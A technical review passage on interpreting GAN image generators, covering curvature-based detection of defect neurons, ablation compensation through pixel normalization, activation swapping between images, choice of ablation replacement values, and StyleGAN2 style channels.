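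To measure it, they change one number in the latent vector at a time, upwards and downwards, until the neuron's activation reaches zero. Let p_R be the distance to the zero point on the right and p_L, a negative number, the distance on the left. The average slopes towards these points are

$$s_R = \frac{a(z + p_R e_d) - a(z)}{p_R} \qquad s_L = \frac{a(z + p_L e_d) - a(z)}{p_L}$$

where e_d marks the latent dimension d that changes. The curvature in that dimension, and its average over all D dimensions, are

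$$C_d = \frac{s_R - s_L}{p_R - p_L} \qquad\qquad \bar{C} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} C_d$$

A strongly negative curvature means a narrow peak. For example, if a neuron has an activation of 4 that reaches zero at distance 2 on both sides, the slopes are −2 and 2, so the curvature is (−2 − 2)/(2 + 2) = −1. If the activation reaches zero only at distance 10, the slopes are −0.4 and 0.4, and the curvature is −0.8/20 = −0.04.

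Curvature depends on how strong an activation is as well as how local it is. When the activation reaches zero on both sides, the formula simplifies to minus the height divided by the product of the two distances. A neuron with an activation of 100 that reaches zero at distance 10 on both sides therefore also has a curvature of −1.

A neuron can activate rarely without activating locally. Suppose a neuron outputs the first number in the latent vector minus 2, or zero if the result is negative. It is active for only 2.3% of random latent vectors, but when active, its output rises linearly with the first number and doesn't depend on the other 511. Selecting neurons by low activation rate would include it, but selecting them by local activation would not, because its curvature is zero.

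If the activation does not reach zero within a distance of 30, the researchers use the end of the search range instead. A distance of 30 is very large, since a random vector of 512 Gaussian numbers has a length of about 22.6 and its individual numbers rarely fall outside −3 to 3. Some of the zero points therefore lie where the generator never operates. In a small test on Progressive GAN faces, however, changing the search range made little difference to the results.

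### Detecting bad images and repairing them

An image's score is the sum of the absolute curvatures of the neurons in layer 4, so it includes both active neurons at a peak and neurons with negative activations at a trough. From 10,000 images per generator, Jeong and colleagues selected the 1,000 with the lowest scores and the 1,000 with the highest.

They then tried to repair the high-scoring images using Tousi and colleagues' graded ablation. They ranked units by the average curvature of their neurons, turned down 100 units per layer, and stopped after layer 4. The table gives average realism scores.

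| Generator | Random images | Low curvature | High curvature | High curvature, after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN, bedrooms | 1.028 | 1.042 | 1.017 | 1.002 |
| Progressive GAN, churches | 1.036 | 1.059 | 1.012 | 1.000 |
| Progressive GAN, faces | 1.076 | 1.132 | 1.011 | 1.018 |
| StyleGAN2, cars | 1.066 | 1.084 | 1.044 | 1.061 |
| StyleGAN2, cats | 1.048 | 1.071 | 1.027 | 1.047 |
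| StyleGAN2, horses | 1.056 | 1.046 | 1.053 | 1.054 |
| StyleGAN2, faces | 1.075 | 1.077 | 1.069 | 1.097 |

In six of the seven generators, the high-curvature images were less realistic than the low-curvature ones. The exception was StyleGAN2 horses, where the low-curvature images scored 1.046 and the high-curvature images scored 1.053, both below the random average.

The researchers also measured perceptual path length, which is how much an image changes when its latent vector moves slightly. The horses fit the general pattern on this measure, with 885.5 for low curvature and 1,552.5 for high curvature. But curvature and path length both measure how sensitive the generator is to small changes in the latent vector, so they could agree even if neither tracked image quality.

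How well curvature detected poor images did not predict how much ablation improved them. Curvature identified poor bedrooms and churches, but ablating the high-curvature units lowered their realism scores, from 1.017 to 1.002 for bedrooms and from 1.012 to 1.000 for churches. On Progressive GAN faces, where detection worked best, ablation raised the score by only 0.007. The largest gain, from 1.069 to 1.097, was on StyleGAN2 faces, where curvature barely separated the two groups.

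A high-curvature unit can therefore indicate a bad image without causing its defects. The unit might activate locally because the whole image is unusual, while other units cause the defect. Turning down the local unit would then remove useful content and leave the defect in place.

Jeong and colleagues suggest instead that the artifacts in bedrooms and churches were too severe for simple ablation. But Tousi and colleagues improved the FID of churches and bedrooms with almost the same procedure, choosing the units with a trained classifier and continuing to layer 6. The two studies also used different images and quality measures, but the contrast suggests that the choice of units was at least part of the problem.

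The gain on StyleGAN2 faces may also not come entirely from repairing defects. After ablation, these images scored higher than both the random faces and the low-curvature ones. Repairing defects could explain a rise to the level of ordinary images, but a score well above that suggests that the faces also became more typical, since Han and colleagues point out that typical images tend to get high realism scores. The study has no control with randomly chosen units, so turning down any 100 units per layer might have produced part of the gain.

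Selecting images by curvature may preserve more variety than truncation does. The low-curvature group had higher precision than the high-curvature group and only slightly lower recall. For StyleGAN2, its recall was also much higher than that of truncated images, although the earlier doubts about recall apply here too.

The calculation is slow because it tests about 20 values for each of the 512 latent numbers, which takes roughly 10,000 runs through the early layers per image. On one graphics card, it took 5.6 seconds per image for the Progressive GAN and 26.4 seconds for StyleGAN2. At that speed, scoring 10,000 StyleGAN2 images takes about three days. Activation rates need only one set of 30,000 runs, and then scoring an image just requires counting.

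### Why harmful neurons might become local

Jeong and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on how GANs train. Near any one latent vector, they approximate the generator and discriminator as linear, so the discriminator's output is a sum of contributions from the neurons in a layer. Training changes the generator's weights to increase that output. For a neuron with activation a, one training step on that latent vector gives

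$$a^{+} = a + \delta\,\|h\|^2$$

where h is the vector of activations in the previous layer. The sign of δ depends on whether the neuron's activation raises or lowers the discriminator's output. If a = 3, δ = −0.1 and the squared length of h is 10, the activation falls to 2. A neuron that lowers the output for many latent vectors would become less active for all of them, and the region where it is active would shrink. Any part of the region that survives training could produce artifacts.

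The researchers followed one defective unit through training and saw its curvature increase as its active area shrank or its peak grew. This is consistent with the explanation, but the evidence comes from a single hand-picked unit, and they say the theoretical reasons for the link are still an open question.

If the explanation held generally, ablating local units should make the discriminator score images as more real. That wouldn't necessarily make them look better to people, since Tousi and colleagues found that the discriminator's output is a poor guide to visible defects. So even if the explanation is right about training, it may not predict which ablations remove visible defects from bedroom images.

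A later method from the same institute is designed to detect sudden changes over time. In *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compare each activation deep inside a diffusion model with its own recent average as the model removes noise. During the first 40% of the steps, they suppress the activations that deviate most. They report fewer visual defects without retraining. Because the threshold is a percentile, the method flags a fixed share of activations in every image, even if the image has no defect.

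## Why chairs survive when their units are switched off

Ablation tests whether a highly ranked unit or neuron matters, but its results can mislead when the rest of the network adjusts. When Bau and colleagues switched off twenty chair units in their conference-room generator, the chairs shrank but remained. Those units may do little to draw chairs, or something else in the network may have made up for their loss. *Difference-in-Differences* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studied a Progressive GAN trained on the same kind of scene and attributed the chairs' survival partly to pixel normalization, a step with no learned weights.

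### Dividing by the root mean square

Pixel normalization is the rescaling that a Progressive GAN applies after each convolution. If a^j is the activation of channel j at one position and M is the number of channels, the rescaled activation is

$$b^j = \frac{a^j}{\beta} \qquad\qquad \beta = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(a^i)^2 + \varepsilon}$$

The constant ε, set to 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. The coefficient β is the root mean square of all the channels at that position, so the rescaled activations always have a root mean square of 1. Each position in each layer has its own β.

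Karras and colleagues added this step to stabilize training. They were surprised that such a heavy-handed constraint did no harm, and on most datasets it barely changed the results.

Suppose a position has four channels with activations (6, 2, 2, 2). The mean of their squares is 12, so β is 3.46 and the rescaled activations are about (1.73, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58). Setting the first channel to zero lowers the mean of the squares to 3 and β to 1.73. The rescaled activations are now about (0, 1.15, 1.15, 1.15), so the other three channels have doubled although the experimenter changed only the first. By Liu and colleagues' own formula, β falls after ablation and the multiplier 1/β increases, although they write that β increases.

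In a real experiment, the units are in one layer and the rescaling happens in later ones, with a convolution in between. The next layer's channels are new weighted sums, so ablation rarely leaves them at exactly zero. The more a channel depended on the ablated units, the more it changes. If the root mean square at a position falls, normalization enlarges every channel there, and this can happen again in each following layer. But if an ablated unit was cancelling out other signals, removing it can raise the root mean square and shrink the other channels.

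Whether rescaling preserves an object depends on which channels the later layers use to draw it. Suppose they draw a chair from the sum of the four channels in the example. Removing the first channel, which supplied half of that sum, has no effect because rescaling returns the sum to 3.46. If the later layers use only the first channel, the signal falls from 1.73 to zero, and rescaling cannot restore it.

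### Four runs of the same generator

Liu and colleagues varied the loss of the units and the rescaling that follows it independently, to separate their effects. They ran the generator with the units intact (u) or ablated (u′), and set the coefficients in layers 4 to 13 to their values from before the ablation (β) or after it (β′). They chose these layers because earlier research had found that they determine the objects in the image. The last column below applies the four runs to the example in which a chair depends on the sum of all the channels.

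| Run | Units | Coefficients | Chair signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(β, u) | Intact | From before ablation | 3.46 |
| Y(β, u′) | Ablated | From before ablation | 1.73 |
| Y(β′, u′) | Ablated | From after ablation | 3.46 |
| Y(β′, u) | Intact | From after ablation | 6.93 |

In an ordinary ablation, the coefficients change from β to β′ when u changes to u′, and there is no difference between Y(β, u) and Y(β′, u′). Holding the coefficients at their original values gives Y(β, u′) instead, which shows that the ablated channel supplied half of the signal.

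Liu and colleagues combine all four runs in a difference-in-differences, a method that economists use to compare how two groups change:

$$\Delta Y = [Y(\beta', u') - Y(\beta', u)] - [Y(\beta, u') - Y(\beta, u)]$$

Each bracket is the effect of ablation under one set of coefficients. The researchers assume that the result is the sum of two parts, Y(β, u) = φ(β, u) + θ(u), where φ is the effect of pixel normalization and θ is the effect of everything else. The θ terms then cancel, leaving in ΔY only the part of the ablation's effect that depends on the coefficients.

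The network may not fit this model. The later convolutions act on rescaled activations, so their effect also depends on β and doesn't cancel. ΔY therefore includes the effects of normalization and of every later operation that responds to the rescaling.

ΔY also doesn't directly measure compensation. In the example, the brackets are −3.46 and −1.73, so ΔY is −1.73 even though rescaling increased the chair signal. ΔY is negative because the new coefficients also amplify the intact channel in Y(β′, u), so removing that channel lowers the chair signal more. Y(β′, u′) − Y(β, u′) is a simpler comparison. The units are ablated in both runs, so the difference is the amount that rescaling restores, here 1.73. The paper's derivation also swaps the two brackets in its last line, which reverses the sign.

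Another weakness of the two runs with mismatched coefficients is that they give the later layers inputs that never occurred in training. The rescaled activations normally have a root mean square of 1, but in the example it is 0.5 in Y(β, u′) and 2 in Y(β′, u). So if an object disappears when the coefficients are held fixed, the cause may be the loss of compensation, or the later layers may be failing on unusually weak input.

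### Lights, paintings and chairs

Liu and colleagues ranked the units by their average causal effect on each kind of object, then switched them off, starting with the highest-ranked. They found three outcomes, which they explained by how many units share the effect and which object has the next-strongest effect at the same place.

| Object | After ablation | Causal effects | Next-strongest object |
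|---|---|---|---|
| Lights | Vanish cleanly | Concentrated in a few units | The original surroundings |
| Paintings | Vanish, but doors and windows appear | Concentrated in a few units | Windows, curtains and doors |
| Chairs | Remain, slightly smaller | Spread over many units | Makes no difference |

Switching off 20 or fewer units removed the lights or the paintings, but the chairs remained even with the top 80 units off, about a sixth of a 512-unit layer. The units with the strongest effects on chairs accounted for no more than half of the total effect. Liu and colleagues argue that rescaling amplifies the weaker chair units, which then make up for the loss.

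For paintings, the researchers examined the units' effects around one point in the image. Before the ablation, the units affected paintings most, but they also had large effects on windows, curtains and doors. After the ablation, the effect on walls had increased, and wall replaced the painting. The effects on curtains, doors and windows were now the largest, and these objects appeared nearby. In the numerical example, a channel for doors would rise from 0.58 to 1.15, which might be enough to produce a door. An experimenter who saw only the new door might conclude that the painting units suppress doors, although they may have no specific connection to doors.

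Ablating the painting units with the original coefficients held fixed removed the paintings and the wall around them, leaving a yellow background. When the coefficients from after the ablation were used instead, wall filled the space where the paintings had been, and doors appeared.

This is relevant to the walls that appeared when Bau and colleagues removed trees in front of churches. If the generator had already computed the wall behind the painting, we might expect to see it in both cases. It was missing under the original coefficients, which suggests that the later layers fill the gap. But the visible wall around the painting vanished too, so the weak input may have destroyed a wall signal that was already there.

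The evidence comes from one architecture and one dataset, and consists largely of example images. Liu and colleagues do not report the average share of chair pixels that disappear when the coefficients are held fixed, so the size of normalization's contribution is unknown.

The explanation is also partly circular. The researchers measured the units' causal effects in the complete generator, with normalization working. If rescaling compensates for the loss of each chair unit, each will seem to have a small effect, even if some contribute much more than others in the unaltered network. Compensation could produce part of the spread-out pattern that is supposed to explain it.

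### Does a conference room need chairs?

Bau and colleagues had suggested another reason in 2018, which is that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned that it is nearly mandatory in the scene. They argued that chairs define a conference room. Windows were similarly hard to remove from their bedroom generator, and they noted that modern building codes require bedrooms to have them.

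The two explanations are compatible, because Bau and colleagues' hypothesis concerns what the generator learned from its training photographs, while Liu and colleagues describe a mechanism in the finished network. If almost every training photograph contains chairs, a small group of units that switches chairs on and off would be of little use. The chair signal could then spread over many units, and normalization would amplify the units left on after an ablation. Neither team tested whether the signals for frequent objects spread over more units.

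Windows were much easier to remove from conference rooms than from bedrooms, even though both generators were Progressive GANs, so pixel normalization alone can't explain the results for windows. The two generators must have learned to draw windows differently, and perhaps the bedroom generator spreads the signal over more units.

One way to test how much normalization contributes would be to ablate the top 80 chair units in many images while keeping the original normalization coefficients fixed. If the chairs remained, the other units would be able to draw them without amplification. If the chairs vanished, compensation would be the likelier explanation, though the problem of weak inputs would still apply.

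The other experiment would repeat the ablations in a generator trained without pixel normalization, so the experimenter would not have to force any coefficients. Bau and colleagues already had such a generator for their comparison of training methods. In short training runs on bedrooms, Karras and colleagues found that adding normalization changed the average distance between small patches of real and generated images only from 4.02 to 4.01, where lower is better. The two kinds of bedroom generator are thus close enough in quality to compare fairly. If windows were just as hard to remove without normalization, rescaling could not be the main reason they persist. Retraining might also change how the generator distributes windows over its units, so the experimenter would have to measure that too.

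### A small effect can hide a large contribution

Ablation measures how well the network performs without a unit, including any compensation by the other units. A small effect shows that the generator can draw the object without the unit, which is what someone trying to erase chairs needs to know, but not that the unit contributed little to the original image. In the example, the first channel supplied half of the chair signal, yet ablating it left the signal unchanged.

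Researchers have found similar compensation in language models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling one attention layer, which combines information from different words, increased the effect of another layer. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) froze all later components except the normalization factor to isolate the role of rescaling, and estimated that rescaling might account for 30% of the compensation. The same mechanism applies to RMSNorm, a common normalization step that also divides by a root mean square.

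In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found a much smaller role for rescaling. In four language models that judged statements true or false, it explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined. They attribute most of the compensation to components that already oppose the signal in the intact model. When the experimenter removes the signal, this opposition weakens too, so the components appear to compensate for the loss. A GAN could contain similar opposing channels, but Liu and colleagues did not look for them.

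Rescaling also has a measurable effect in current video generators. In *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations*, Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied models in which one channel is often more than 50 times the average size. When they set this channel to zero in the first frame and along parts of the borders of later frames, the next block of layers changed the activations there by 1.3 to 1.5 times the normal amount. Raising the channel to 2.5 times its overall maximum roughly halved the changes. They attribute this to normalization, which fixes the total size across channels, so a very large channel takes up most of the total and leaves less for the others.

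This makes other ablations of large channels harder to interpret. Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026) found in *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* that image quality collapsed when they zeroed the largest channels in several diffusion models, but hardly changed when they zeroed the same number of small ones. Some of that damage could come from amplifying the remaining channels.

The contrast between lights and chairs also appears in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images from written prompts. In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) removed the style of Van Gogh by setting 23 neurons to zero, although this also damaged unrelated images. The model could still draw dogs after they zeroed all 14 neurons identified for dogs. They concluded that information about dogs is spread across the network, but did not test whether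 other neurons compensated.

A control from image recognition could help separate the two possibilities. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares removing a block of layers with making artificial changes of the same size that are unrelated to what the block computed. Compensation in that model depended on the block's content, not on the size of the change. In a GAN, an experimenter could compare ablating chair units with making an unrelated change that lowers β by the same amount in the later layers. If chairs grew stronger after the unrelated change, rescaling alone would be enough to amplify them.

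## Swapping activations between two images instead of setting them to zero

Most of the ablations described so far set activations to zero, which is an unusual value for units that are nearly always active. Even when zero is common for a unit, it may be unusual given the values of the other units. Suppose two units are both high in images with trees and both zero in images without them. Setting only the first to zero in an image with trees creates a combination that no latent vector produces. If the image then degrades, the unit may have been important, or the later layers may have failed on unfamiliar input.

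Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two sources of damage deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information the original activation carried. Spoofing happens when the replacement value carries misleading information, which may fit a different input or contradict the other units.

One way to avoid unfamiliar values is to take the replacement activations from another generated image. Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues used such swaps in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* (2018) to look for groups of channels that can change independently of the rest. Their method needs no segmentation network or other labels.

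### Disentangled transformations

A transformation, in their sense, is a change to generated images, such as giving each face different hair. It is disentangled if an experimenter can produce it by changing only a chosen set of channels, and if every resulting picture is one that the generator could have made anyway. With r for a layer's activations and f for the later layers, the transformation T must satisfy

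$$T(f(r)) = f(T'(r))$$

where T′ changes only the chosen channels.

Earlier work looked for this kind of separation in the latent vector, with one number for each property. But the numbers in a latent vector are statistically independent, while properties such as hair colour and skin colour are correlated in real photographs. Channels inside the generator can be correlated across images and still be changed separately.

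The result of a swap depends on which combinations the generator can produce. Besserve and colleagues call a set of channels modular if any values it takes in one image can occur together with any values the remaining channels take in another. Suppose one group of channels determines the background and the rest determine the animal, and the generator draws crabs on beaches and deer in forests. The two groups are modular only if the generator can also draw crabs in forests and deer on beaches.

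The researchers prove that two groups are modular if they depend on different numbers in the latent vector. In a typical GAN, the first layer mixes all the latent numbers into every channel, so the proof doesn't apply and the modules have to be found by experiment.

### Making a hybrid image

The basic operation is hybridization:

1. Draw two latent vectors, generate an image from each, and record the activations in one layer.
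2. Choose a set of channels in that layer.
3. Combine the second image's maps for the chosen channels with the first image's maps for all the others.
4. Run the remaining layers on this mixture to produce the hybrid.

If four channels have activations (6, 2, 2, 2) at some position in the first image and (1, 5, 3, 4) at the same position in the second, swapping the first two channels changes the first image's activations to (1, 5, 2, 2). Each value comes from a normal run of the generator, although the four may never have occurred together.

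To measure what a set of channels E affects, the researchers make many hybrids and average how much each pixel changes:

$$\text{IM}(E) = \mathbb{E}_{z_1, z_2}\big|f(r_E(z_2),\, r_{\overline{E}}(z_1)) - f(r(z_1))\big|$$

Averaging the result over the colour channels gives an influence map with one number per pixel. The absolute value is necessary because a swap may brighten a pixel in one pair of images and darken it in another.

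Unlike IoU, an influence map is causal evidence, but it captures only what differs between images. A channel with the same activations in every image has an influence of zero, even if the generator can't draw a face without it. Swapping chair units between two conference rooms would mostly replace one chair signal with another, so it wouldn't show whether the generator needs those units to draw chairs.

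### From influence maps to modules

To choose which channels to swap together, Besserve and colleagues compute an influence map for each channel separately and then group channels with similar maps. They smooth each map, mark the quarter of its pixels with the highest values, and put the results in a matrix S with one row per channel. Non-negative matrix factorization then approximates S as a product:

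$$S \approx WH$$

The rows of H are K template regions, and W holds the weight of each template in each channel's map. A channel with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 joins the first group. The researchers choose K.

For a toy generator in which each module has some area of the image that only it affects, they prove that this factorization recovers the true modules. In real generators, some influence maps spread over the regions of several groups. Marking a fixed quarter of the pixels also hides the difference between a channel that affects only the mouth and one that affects the whole picture.

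The grouping depends only on where a channel has an effect, not on what the effect is. A channel that changes hair colour and one that changes hair length would therefore be in the same group. Like activation rates, the grouping works best when the training photographs are aligned.

### Faces, birds and teddy bears

The researchers tested four generators. Three were trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and the fourth on ImageNet. One of the four, the β-VAE, is a variational autoencoder rather than a GAN. It is trained to compress images and reconstruct them.

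| Generator | Training images | What the three modules affected |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | CelebA | Background; face; hair |
| DCGAN | CelebA | Eyes, mouth and top of the head; rest of the face; sides of the image |
| BEGAN | CelebA, cropped more tightly | Hair; eye contours, mouth and nose; eyelids and face shape |
| BigGAN-deep | ImageNet | Various mixtures of object, background, colour and texture |

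In the β-VAE, swapping the face module put the second person's features into the first portrait and kept the hair, with no visible seam. The DCGAN's hybrids also looked good, but its modules correspond less closely to recognizable parts of a portrait.

To choose the number of groups for the β-VAE, the researchers clustered two overlapping samples of its channels and checked whether the channels that appeared in both got the same label each time. With three groups, more than 90% did, and agreement dropped considerably with four. This shows that the grouping is reproducible, but not that the groups are modular, since a single group containing every channel would score 100%.

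For BEGAN, they also measured image quality on 10,000 images of each kind. Depending on the module, the FID between hybrids and real photographs was 2.2%, 14.3% or 15.8% higher than for unaltered generated images. This is a mild loss of quality, but a module that barely changes the picture would also score well. Swapping equally large random sets of channels would show how much of the quality is due to the choice of modules.

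Swapping channels in a single BEGAN layer had little visible effect, so the researchers had to swap channels from the same group in two successive layers, 5 and 6. They attribute this to the network's greater depth. The hair module in one layer doesn't seem to control hair by itself, since the first image's other activations can apparently restore much of the original.

BigGAN-deep allowed swaps between images of different classes. Hybrids of a rooster and an ostrich showed almost the same bird against a changed background. Hybrids of a koala and a teddy bear included a teddy bear in a tree, and an animal with a teddy bear's texture and a koala's colour. These hybrids also worked better with swaps in two successive layers. Each block of this network receives the latent vector and class label directly, so the blocks after the swap still receive the first image's vector and label.

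Some modules produced poorer pictures than others, and it isn't always clear what a hybrid shows. Four image classifiers were split between "koala" and "teddy bear" on two of three sample hybrids.

If no latent vector produces a picture like the teddy bear in a tree, the swap that made it isn't disentangled by the paper's own definition, however convincing the result. The swap is a useful extrapolation, but not evidence that the channels are modular in the strict sense. The abstract of the later conference version of *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* describes modularity more cautiously, as achieved "to a certain degree".

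### Choosing a replacement value

A value from another image is one of several alternatives to zero, and each tests something different.

| Replacement | Question it answers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | What does the network produce when the unit outputs nothing? | Zero may be an unfamiliar input, so the damage can exceed the unit's contribution |
| The unit's mean | What changes when the unit no longer varies from image to image? | A unit that is always at 0 or 10 may have a mean of 5, which it never outputs |
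| A value from another image | Which differences between the two images does the unit carry? | It brings in conflicting information and misses whatever the images share |
| The constant that does least harm | How well can the network do without the unit's information about this image? | The constant may keep a common feature switched on |

Li and Janson define the last option as the constant a* that minimizes the average difference, or loss L, between the altered network's output and the original output:

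$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(M(x, a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here M(x) is the normal output for input x, and M(x, a) is the output with the component fixed at a. There is no formula for a*, so experimenters search for it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts a at the component's mean and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on separate examples no longer improves.

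Li and Janson compared the replacements in GPT-2 small, a language model, on sentences that it had to complete with the right name. For the median component, substituting the best constant raised the loss 11.1% as much as substituting zero did, and 33.0% as much as substituting the mean did. By their reasoning, the remaining 89% of the damage from zero was spoofing.

Replacing a component's value with one it had produced on another input did not solve the problem. Replacing it with the best constant, the one with the lowest average loss, caused 17.7% as much loss. A value from another input is independent of the current input, so its expected loss is an average of the losses from using fixed values, and none of those can be lower than the loss from the best constant.

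Replacing a unit's output with the constant that does the least harm doesn't suit every experiment. Suppose a unit outputs 8 in the 90% of church images that contain trees and 0 in the rest. The least harmful constant would be near 8, which would leave most images intact, including their trees, and might add trees to the others, so this kind of ablation would be useless for erasing trees. Applying the method to a GAN also requires a measure of harm, and comparing pixels could give a different constant from comparing objects.

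More recent evidence suggests that the choice between zero and the mean often doesn't change a study's conclusions. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied circuits, small sets of components that appear to be responsible for a task, in five language models on six tasks. They ablated each task's circuit, once with zero and once with the mean, and measured accuracy on every task. The accuracy drops from the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits made of large components, and 0.86 or 0.80 for circuits made of individual neurons, depending on how the neurons were selected.

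The size of the effect was less stable in some models. A circuit's necessity here is the accuracy lost by ablating it, minus the accuracy lost by ablating a random set of the same size, divided by normal accuracy. For one set of neuron circuits in Llama-3.2-3B Instruct, necessity was 0.49 when activations were set to zero and 0.36 when they were set to the mean.

These results are compatible with those of Li and Janson, because the damage from two methods can be highly correlated without being equal. If setting activations to zero always did twice as much harm as setting them to the mean, the correlation would still be 1. Li and Subramani also counted only right and wrong answers, and those counts can stay the same while the loss rises. Both studies concern language models, and a generated image can get gradually worse in ways that a count of correct answers would not show. The agreement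 they found between zero and the mean therefore may not hold for GANs.

### Natural parts in an unnatural combination

Swapping guarantees that each part of the mixture is natural, but not that the whole mixture is. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two activations whose natural values fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1), both on the disc's edge, gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc.

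They prove that repeatedly swapping single activations will eventually leave the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. Swapping whole modules relaxes this requirement, because channels within a module may depend on each other as long as the module is independent of the rest. For example, if two channels always rise together, swapping both preserves the pattern that swapping only one would break.

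An unnatural combination does no harm if the difference has no effect on the later layers. It is more serious if it activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In a small example, they add the average difference between two classes to inputs from one class, and the network's output switches to the other class. But for one of the inputs, the whole signal comes from a unit that is inactive for every natural member of either class. An experimenter who saw only the output would draw the wrong conclusion about how the network normally recognizes that class.

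Such cases are hard to detect by checking whether the altered activations look natural. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models, so they knew which interventions had succeeded through those pathways. They tried to identify these interventions by measuring how far the altered activations were from the nearest natural ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a pronoun task, and never above 0.62 on any task.

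One test forced later units back into their natural ranges and measured how much of the effect disappeared. It worked better when the pathway pushed individual units outside those ranges, with scores of 0.82 to 1.00. When each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the scores fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A swap can create this second situation. In a GAN, an experimenter could restrict the later layers in the same way and check whether the transferred hair remains, but even if it did, the combination could still be unnatural.

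The planted pathways may make the problem look more common than it is. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their natural ranges. However, this check, too, can miss unnatural combinations.

The result of a swap also depends on the pair of images. If a module affects hair length and both people have short hair, the swap changes little. A module that changes a pixel by 0.4 in half of the pairs and not at all in the others has the same average influence as one that always changes it by 0.2. Reporting the spread across pairs would distinguish the two modules.

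In image editing, the result of a swap can depend on how well the two images match. Suzuki, Koyama and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Controllable Image Synthesis with Internal Representation Collaging*, copied all the channels in one region, such as a dog's open mouth, from one image into another, and found that the two regions needed to be only roughly aligned. But Chong, Lee and Forsyth (2021), in *StyleGAN of All Trades*, found that copying features from a left-facing face to a right-facing one caused awkward misalignments, and that the method also failed to join very different landscapes smoothly.

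They replaced the abrupt swap with a gradual blend of the two images' activations, and 87.6% of users preferred the output to Suzuki and colleagues' results. For faces in different poses, they also aligned the poses before blending. Both steps improve the pictures but make the method a weaker test of what particular units cause, because they change many activations besides the ones under study.

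## Ranking the style channels of StyleGAN2

Each feature channel in StyleGAN2 has a style channel, a single number that sets how strongly the next convolution uses that feature. An experimenter can raise or lower one style channel while leaving the others alone. This is a much smaller intervention than swapping groups of activations between two images, which changes many numbers at once.

### From latent vector to style channel

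StyleGAN2's mapping network turns the latent vector z into an intermediate vector w, which also has 512 numbers. Each layer l then computes its own style channels by multiplying w by a learned matrix and adding a learned constant:

$$z \;\rightarrow\; w \;\rightarrow\; s_l = A_l w + b_l$$

The style channels act on the weights of the layer's convolution. If v_ijk is the weight from input channel i to output channel j at position k of the filter, the layer uses

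$$v'_{ijk} = s_i\, v_{ijk} \qquad\qquad v''_{ijk} = \frac{v'_{ijk}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,k} (v'_{ijk})^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

The first step is equivalent to multiplying the whole map of channel i by s_i. The second, called demodulation, rescales the weights so that each output channel stays at a standard size. According to *Editing in Style* (2020), the original StyleGAN also scales each channel by one number, and StyleGAN's makers showed that this scaling is enough to determine the whole picture, since the first layer always receives the same input.

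If a filter has two input channels, both with a weight of 1, and the style values are 3 and 1, the weights after demodulation are 0.95 and 0.32. Setting the first style value to zero changes them to 0 and 1, which roughly triples the second channel's weight. Most StyleGAN2 layers have hundreds of input channels, though, so changing one usually affects the others far less than in this example. Pixel normalization can cause a similar side effect in a Progressive GAN.

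*StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) lists 9,088 style channels for the model that makes 1,024 by 1,024 pixel images. Of these, 6,048 scale feature maps and 3,040 belong to small layers that convert features into colour at each resolution.

| Resolution | Channels acting on feature maps | Channels acting on colour output |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 512 | 512 |
| 8 × 8 to 64 × 64 | 1,024 at each of four resolutions | 512 at each of four resolutions |
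| 128 × 128 | 768 | 256 |
| 256 × 256 | 384 | 128 |
| 512 × 512 | 192 | 64 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 96 | 32 |

All 9,088 values come from the same 512 numbers in w, so changing one style channel alone usually gives a combination that no w would produce, even if the new value is ordinary for that channel. Wu and colleagues saw signs of this when they searched for settings to reproduce a real photograph. Searching over the style channels directly gave the most accurate copies, but editing those copies produced the worst artifacts. Searching over w gave the least accurate copies and the most natural edits.

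### Disentanglement scores

Wu and colleagues compared the sets of numbers inside StyleGAN2 by training simple models to predict facial attributes from each set. Informativeness is the accuracy of those predictions. Disentanglement is high if each number is linked to at most one attribute, and completeness is high if each attribute is linked to at most one number.

The researchers generated 500,000 faces and scored them with classifiers for 40 attributes, such as gray hair or lipstick. They kept the 31 attributes that were neither too rare nor too common. For each of these, they used only the 2% of faces with the highest scores and the 2% with the lowest.

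| Space | Numbers per image | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent vector z | 512 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Intermediate vector w | 512 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Style channels | 9,088 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

In a second experiment, they gave each layer a different w, which made the images somewhat less natural. These layer-specific vectors scored 0.54 for disentanglement, and the style channels scored 0.63. The style channels' drop from 0.75 to 0.63 shows how much the score depends on the images and attributes tested.

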